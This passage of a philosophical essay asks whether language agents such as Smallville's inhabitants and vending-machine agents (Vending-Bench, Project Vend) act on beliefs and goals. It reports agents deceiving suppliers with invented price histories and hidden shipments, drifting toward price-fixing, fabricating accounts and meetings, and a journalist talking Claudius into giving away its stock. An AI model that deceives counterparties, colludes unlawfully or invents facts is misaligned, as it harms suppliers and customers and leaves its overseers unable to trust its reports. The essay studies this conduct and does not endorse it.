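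The language model, though, might control the characters as a novelist does. Its prompts are third-person questions, such as whether John should react to seeing his son in the garden, or how Eddy would respond to his father. If the model answers by forming beliefs about what Eddy would do, then by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own condition Eddy has no beliefs, just as a novelist's hero has none. They respond by counting the model as part of the agent, like a person's cerebral cortex, which doesn't control the person from outside. Their argument then supports beliefs and desires in the whole system but not in the character.

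Whether a stored aim amounts to a desire is also disputed. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne Université course slides on the debate, Butlin accepted in 2024 that the inhabitants of Smallville are agents but doubted that they have desires. He used Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees without finding anything good about it. The man's state combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it has no connection with anything else he cares about. Human desires tend to grow, fade and adjust to one another, while the aims in Smallville come from the designers. Isabella's stated interests did change, however. After other inhabitants suggested things like a Shakespeare reading for her party, she began to say that she was very interested in literature. But Park and colleagues attributed this to the model being trained to be agreeable, and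 going along with other people's suggestions is hardly the kind of adjustment Butlin had in mind. His doubt matters more for wellbeing than for HOT-3, since Quinn's radio man does combine what he believes with an aim.

### A route to agency without beliefs

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different threshold, which mentions neither consciousness nor belief. An agent, on their account, is a system that things can be *up to*. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. What an agent does always depends on three things: the history it can draw on, which includes what it has learned and achieved, the range of ways in which it is able to act, and its surroundings. Its actions and goals then influence these in turn.

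They conclude that the language models of the time were not agents. They also think Smallville's architecture could be a way forward, especially in combination with modules like Coscientist, a system that used a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. The architecture is attractive because Klaus's evening depends on what happened to him in particular, unlike a fresh conversation with a chatbot, which isn't affected by what happened the day before. Smallville's agents can do only what the game can display, and the extra modules would widen that range.

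### The model, the character or the whole system

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) maintain that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT themselves have beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about a model without a scaffold, because its desires may not be stable enough. Smallville illustrates this worry, since a single model produced the behaviour of Sam, who was running for mayor, Tom, who disliked him, and Tamara, who didn't know who was running. If the model is the only agent in Smallville, it had all these attitudes at once.

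The model may still have beliefs of its own, for example that cafés sell coffee, and Cappelen and Dever's view doesn't depend on what happened in Smallville. But the model didn't learn in training that Isabella's party starts at five. The simulation didn't change its weights, and the only lasting record of the party was in the agents' memories.

If the researchers had swapped Tom's memory and description with Isabella's and kept the same model, the figure labelled "Tom" would have started inviting people to a party. If they had instead replaced the model with a newer one, Isabella would presumably still have held her party. The particular beliefs and aims come from the memory, but they have no effect unless a model reads them and a scaffold carries out the model's output. So if anything acts on them, it is the model together with its memory and scaffold.

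The character Isabella is a candidate for acting on beliefs and goals only in a loose sense. "Isabella" can mean a fictional woman who has a café, or the system that uses her stored memories. As in role-play generally, a real process selects the next action even though the character is fictional, but that process belongs to the system.

A harder case is the context window. The 2025 article on indicators of consciousness assesses particular systems, so anyone who applies HOT-3 has to decide first where the system ends. If the context window is outside it, the sentence "The party is at five" is like a poster that the model reads. Only a hidden state could then play the role of the belief. If the context window is inside, the sentence itself is a candidate. Each choice gives different answers to the four questions:

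| The system is … | Belief role | Goal role | Combination | Loop with an environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Nothing lasting about the town | Nothing lasting | Possible in its hidden states, but untested here | With its context window, memory and the town |
| The model and its context window | Yes, until the scaffold clears the text | Yes, until the scaffold clears the text | Within one answer | With its stored memory and the town |
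| The model, memory and scaffold | Yes, for days | Yes, for days | Some evidence, no controlled test | With the town |

As the last column shows, drawing the boundary around the model alone excludes most of the beliefs but makes the agent's own notes part of its surroundings, so the model alone has a richer environment than the whole system does. I don't think anything in Smallville requires us to use the same boundary for every purpose. But only the widest boundary includes the states that would have to serve as beliefs guiding the agent's actions over days.

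It also comes closest to the *general* system that HOT-3 requires. The scaffold keeps all of an inhabitant's observations, conclusions and plans in one list and in one language, and can in principle retrieve any of them for any decision. It doesn't always retrieve the right one, as the failure to go to a party shows.

The second half of the loop question asks whether success has shaped the system, and the answer is not a clear yes under any of the boundaries. OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo to follow instructions, not to run a café, and Park and colleagues report no measure of whether the inhabitants got better at reaching their aims. According to the slides, Butlin called them agents because memory, reflection and stated goals would let them learn which actions serve those goals. If nobody had come to the party, Isabella's memory might have recorded an empty café, but the model would have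 had to infer that the party had failed. Voyager, an agent from the same year that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss, learned from success more plainly. It played Minecraft, and whenever it made a new item, it saved the instructions that had worked and built on them later.

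## Choosing tools and actions over long tasks: agents that run a shop

An agent that runs a shop loses money when it orders the wrong goods or sets a foolish price, and its account balance shows the loss. Isabella would have lost nothing if her party had failed. Several groups have given language agents shops to run, some simulated and some real. The records show what information the agent received, what it wrote and what it did next, so we can ask whether a belief about the shop explains an action, whether evidence changed that belief, and whether the agent then acted differently.

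### How a tool call works

A language model can't look inside a fridge or charge a customer, so it acts through the scaffold, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the "harness". The list of tools in the context window specifies the details each tool needs, and the model writes its request in a fixed format, for example:

`{"tool": "set_price", "item": "cola", "price": 2.20}`

The scaffold runs the matching program and adds the result to the context window, for example "Cola now costs $2.20". The model has no other way to observe the shop, so if the program returns a wrong number, the model has the wrong number too.

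Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual pattern for such agents in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought and then an action, the scaffold adds an observation, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a shop agent begins the day by requesting the stock list, which shows six cans of cola. The sales record shows customers buy about ten a day at $2 each. The model writes that the cola will run out today and calls the email tool to order 60 cans from a supplier at $1 each. The scaffold sends the email and reports "Email sent", which doesn't mean the cans have arrived.

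The model then has to choose a price for cola. Suppose earlier price changes suggest that sales fall by 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent the price rises above $2. At $2, the shop sells 10 cans a day at a profit of $1 each and makes $10. At $2.20, it sells 8.5 cans a day on average and makes 8.5 × $1.20 = $10.20. At $2.50, it sells 6.25 and makes about $9.40. An agent trying to maximise profit should therefore request a price of about $2.20. If it had instead been told to empty the machine by Friday, the same beliefs about customers would favour a price below $2.

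### Waiting for a delivery

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had language agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and owed a fee of $2 a day. It could search the web, email wholesalers, check its balance and instruct a second agent, which stocked the machine, set prices and collected the cash. Another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula much like the one for cola determined what customers bought. In each round, the main agent could read the last 30,000 tokens of its history and store notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

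The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods. Each model had five runs, and one person with no experience of the task played for five hours.

| | Average score | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | still selling after 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
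| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of its stock and average sales, and noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the person had missed. One order for energy drinks listed the cans remaining, the daily sales and the money available, so the agent's picture of the shop explains the order well. But the agent also kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. It wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never retrieved one, so the summaries couldn't play the role of beliefs, however accurate they were.

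Most failures began with the reasonable expectation that goods would arrive on the date given in the supplier's email. That morning, the agent treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to stock the machine. The attempt failed when the goods arrived later in the day, as they sometimes did. The agent could have waited a few hours and checked again, but many agents drew a different conclusion.

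In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrote, incorrectly, that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee was charged as usual, it reported this to the FBI as theft.

This conduct makes some sense given the agent's premises. If a business has closed, a continuing charge is a mistake or a theft, and it is reasonable to report a theft. But the charge was also evidence that the business was still open. A failed delivery or an unexpected fee usually has several possible explanations, and the agent has to work out which of its beliefs to give up. This agent kept its false belief that the business had closed and explained the charge away.

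The belief explains less of the agent's behavior as the run goes on. Many messages later, the agent wrote that the laws of physics made the business impossible. A simpler explanation is that the most likely continuation of a series of desperate messages is a more desperate one. Claude 3.5 Haiku escalated in the same way. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier a demand every day, shortening the deadline from thirty days to one second.

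Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run. It had written that its business had failed, and it did little of use for hundreds of messages. Then it began to narrate its situation as a story, in which the agent reread an old email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried stocking the machine again and soon made some sales. Its belief changed in response to evidence that had been in its inbox for some time, and its actions changed accordingly.

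The worst run by o3-mini failed for a different reason. The model repeatedly wrote that it was moving on to the next day, but it named the tool in an ordinary sentence instead of using the required format. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. The text reads like an intention, but it caused no action, and the model didn't try something else when no result appeared in its context window.

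Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused the failures. Across models, the day the 30,000-token memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could read more of its history.

### A year of trading

These models are now old. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, simulates a year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 after starting with $500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

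A large balance shows that an agent avoided the worst mistakes for a year, but not how it did so. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents running vending machines at several sites, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent could do quite well by following a few fixed rules, such as reordering whenever stock falls below 20.

Individual decisions are more informative. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that the model had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". A belief that suppliers are honest would explain the payment, but so would a habit of agreeing to whatever an email proposes.

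Deception is harder to explain as a habit of agreeing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. To carry out such a policy, the system has to register that a second shipment has arrived and then write emails that conceal it. The agent's aim of making money explains why the emails differ from its record of the shipment. This is better evidence of a belief and a goal working together than an honest email would be, because an honest email could just repeat the record. But the models were trained on a great deal of text about hard bargaining, and some of these tricks may be common tactics repeated from it.

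According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices with its competitors might break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The belief didn't prevent the action, but it may still have affected how the model acted. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit may knowingly break the law, but perhaps more discreetly than one who has never heard of it. To find out what effect the belief had, researchers would have to compare these runs with runs set in a fictional country where price-fixing is legal.

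### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the shelves. The agent, called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by selling popular products. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the company's Slack.

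Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It had both the price and the instruction to make a profit in its context window, but it didn't connect them. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, then sold them at a loss. In that case Claudius lacked the relevant belief, though it could have acquired it with one search.

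Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, and one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. It agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Its stated belief and its plan had both changed, but within days it was offering discounts again. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, and it also suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. The first explanation implies that Claudius no longer had its conclusion available when the next customer asked, whereas under the second it might have had the conclusion and given the discount anyway.

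Claudius invented some of the premises it acted on. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to email the company's security team. Its notes later recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. It then went back to work. If the notes helped to end the episode, the agent behaved more sensibly because one false belief had replaced another.

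### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic had given the newer models better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, but hadn't trained a model to run a shop. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The system now acted on accurate cost information more often, partly because its designers had told it when to look that information up.

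A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

An agent pursuing a goal tends to find another method when one is blocked. As discount codes became rarer, money went to customers in other ways, as it would if the agents were trying to please them. If Claudius had merely had a habit of handing out codes, the losses should have shrunk as the codes did. Anthropic compares the models' outlook to that of a friend who wants to be nice. But the comparison with the first phase isn't controlled, because the shop was also selling more, and a larger shop will have more refunds whatever its manager wants. An experiment could block refunds and credits in turn and see whether gifts increased.

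Other episodes show beliefs changing in response to information. A member of staff proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour was enthusiastic. When another mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, Seymour cancelled the plan and said it would stick to legal ways of helping with bulk purchases. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, but withdrew the offer when someone told it that it had no authority to hire and that the wage was below the legal minimum. In both cases the agent changed its decision as soon as it learned the new information, without any retraining.

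People could sway Claudius with false claims nearly as well as with true ones. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one person claimed that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. It later announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to step in.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had still more success when Anthropic lent them the system. *This Is What Happened When an AI Agent Was Put in Charge of the Office Snack Machine*, a first-person account in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes how one of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced that everything was free. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000. There were no sensors,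 so the agent's only information about the machine's contents came from what people entered or told it.

An agent running a shop has to believe people most of the time, but Claudius erred by giving a joke and a stock record similar weight. The Soviet story changed how Claudius described itself and what it tried to do, and it changed its prices accordingly. It was acting on premises and an aim, but it took both from whoever had talked to it longest. The monitor in HOT-3's second clause is for perceptions rather than text, but Claudius seems to have lacked a similar check on what people told it.

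### Keeping the same goal

An agent might also fail because it drifts from its goal during a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a tendency to continue patterns in the text, which grew as the text became longer. The small Gemma model behaved similarly when it kept pressing whichever button appeared most often in its record.

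The same Claude model gave up its vending machine after about 18 simulated days, writing that the business no longer existed. If it believed this, it could still have wanted a profit and seen no way to make one. Giving up would look the same if the agent had lost the goal, so a study of goal drift has to separate the two cases, for instance by correcting the false belief and checking whether the agent goes back to work.

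Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. This should have helped, but sales didn't rise, and the model often just waited for the next day. The results varied a lot from run to run, but they fit better with an agent that responds to the threat of bankruptcy than with one that steadily aims to make money.

Newer models may drift less from their original task. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to guide them as a new goal and lost sight of the original request, and that Astra keeps track of the overall task. But OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no measurement of drift there. A comparison on the same test, with the same competing pressures, would be more informative.

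### Tasks that take a person days

METR, which tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first Claudius, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. These figures are the time people take, so an agent may need much less, and it still fails half the tasks of that length.

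Long tasks are hard to finish by producing one plausible step after another. Suppose a task has 500 steps, the agent gets each right 99 per cent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of success (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, its chance rises to about 61 per cent (0.999⁵⁰⁰). To finish long tasks reliably, an agent must either make extremely few errors or detect and repair them. To detect an error, it has to compare how things are with how they should be at that point, which involves something like a belief and something like a goal.

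If the task is also new, the agent can't be repeating a memorised sequence. Success is then some evidence of instrumental reasoning, and the evidence is stronger the less the task resembles the training data. It isn't proof, because training can also produce good general routines. For example, the routine "when a test fails, read the error message and change the line it mentions" will repair many errors in programs that nobody has seen before. Similarly, a rat can get through a long maze by habit if each corner triggers the right turn.

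Investigators still find it useful to explain agents' behavior in terms of beliefs and goals. In August 2026, METR investigated a real incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, and it explained the agents' behavior mainly by what they were trying to find out.

### Whose goal is it?

Claudius ran a shop for profit because it was instructed to. One might object that the goal is Anthropic's, and that Claudius is no more an agent than a letter that carries out its sender's wishes.

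People often take on goals from others. A new employee who is told to sell ice cream will look up the weather, order more for a hot weekend and put up a sign. Her manager gave her the goal, but her own beliefs and pursuit of that goal explain what she does. An instruction can likewise serve as a goal for an agent, whoever wrote it. Someone else also chooses a letter's destination, but a letter has no beliefs about the route and doesn't change course when a road closes.

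The employee has a reason for taking on the goal, and Claudius may not. She wants her wages, and she might refuse to sell ice cream that had made people ill. An agent without further desires like these has no basis for dropping a borrowed goal. That may matter a good deal for its welfare or its responsibility, but it matters less for whether the agent reasons from means to ends. The objection also doesn't fit Claudius's generosity, since its instructions told it to make a profit. If its eagerness to please was a goal, that goal came from training. Anthropic did that training too, but people don't choose the sources of their first desires either.

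### Agents that make themselves

Another objection comes from enactivism, the view that minds arise from the activity by which a living body keeps itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue on this basis that language models are not autonomous agents. They find that models fail two conditions and partly fail a third:

- **Individuality:** an agent is the product of its own activity. A bacterium that stops feeding falls apart, while a language model's activity neither produces nor directly affects it.
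- **Normativity:** an agent generates its own norms or goals. For the bacterium, food is good because the bacterium needs it to survive.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** an agent is the origin and the lasting source of its dealings with its surroundings.

Adding a scaffold brings a model only a little closer to meeting these conditions. Claudius's notes came from its own activity and affected what it did later, so the model and its memory together meet more of the first condition than the model alone. But the notes didn't keep the system in existence, and bankruptcy would have ended the experiment without damaging the model. An agent that needs prompting to keep going also isn't the steady source of its own activity, as the third condition requires. In Vending-Bench, whenever a model wrote text without using a tool, the scaffold sent it a message telling it to continue its mission.

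Barandiaran and Almendros are probably right that a shop agent isn't autonomous in their sense, but it could still choose actions on the basis of beliefs and goals. They grant that language models can take part in "purpose-structured" tasks, even though the purpose isn't the model's own. HOT-3 concerns the structure of the process, under the assumption that the right computations are enough. An enactivist rejects that assumption and presumably wouldn't treat meeting HOT-3 as evidence of consciousness. The disagreement is therefore about whether belief-guided action needs a living body, which results from an agent running a vending machine won't settle.

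### A long chain of trained responses

Evidence from shops is more useful against a simpler objection, that the agent has learned many good responses and strings them together. On this view, low stock triggers an order, a complaint triggers an apology, and a year of such responses looks like management. Each of the models' successes, on its own, could be such a response.

The two explanations differ most when one fact has several unusual consequences. Suppose the only cola supplier closes when the shop has 40 cans left. The obvious response is to look for another supplier, which training could easily have taught. An agent that combines the fact with its aim of making a profit should also charge more for the remaining cans, stop promising cola to customers and cancel its planned advertisement. If its instructions are to keep regular customers happy even if profit falls, it should instead leave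 the price alone and save the cans for them. A learned response to the words "supplier closed" would be unlikely to produce all the correct changes, particularly if the researchers also vary the goal.

Researchers could run this test by changing one line in a saved copy of an agent's history, restarting the agent from that point and comparing its next hundred actions with those of an unchanged copy. They would need enough runs to average out the randomness of sampling. The changed line should sometimes be false, such as a record of a cola delivery that never came. An agent with a working belief would then try to sell cola it didn't have, and would stop when it found the shelf empty. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the histories of real cafés, stores and radio stations that agents operate can become repeatable tests.
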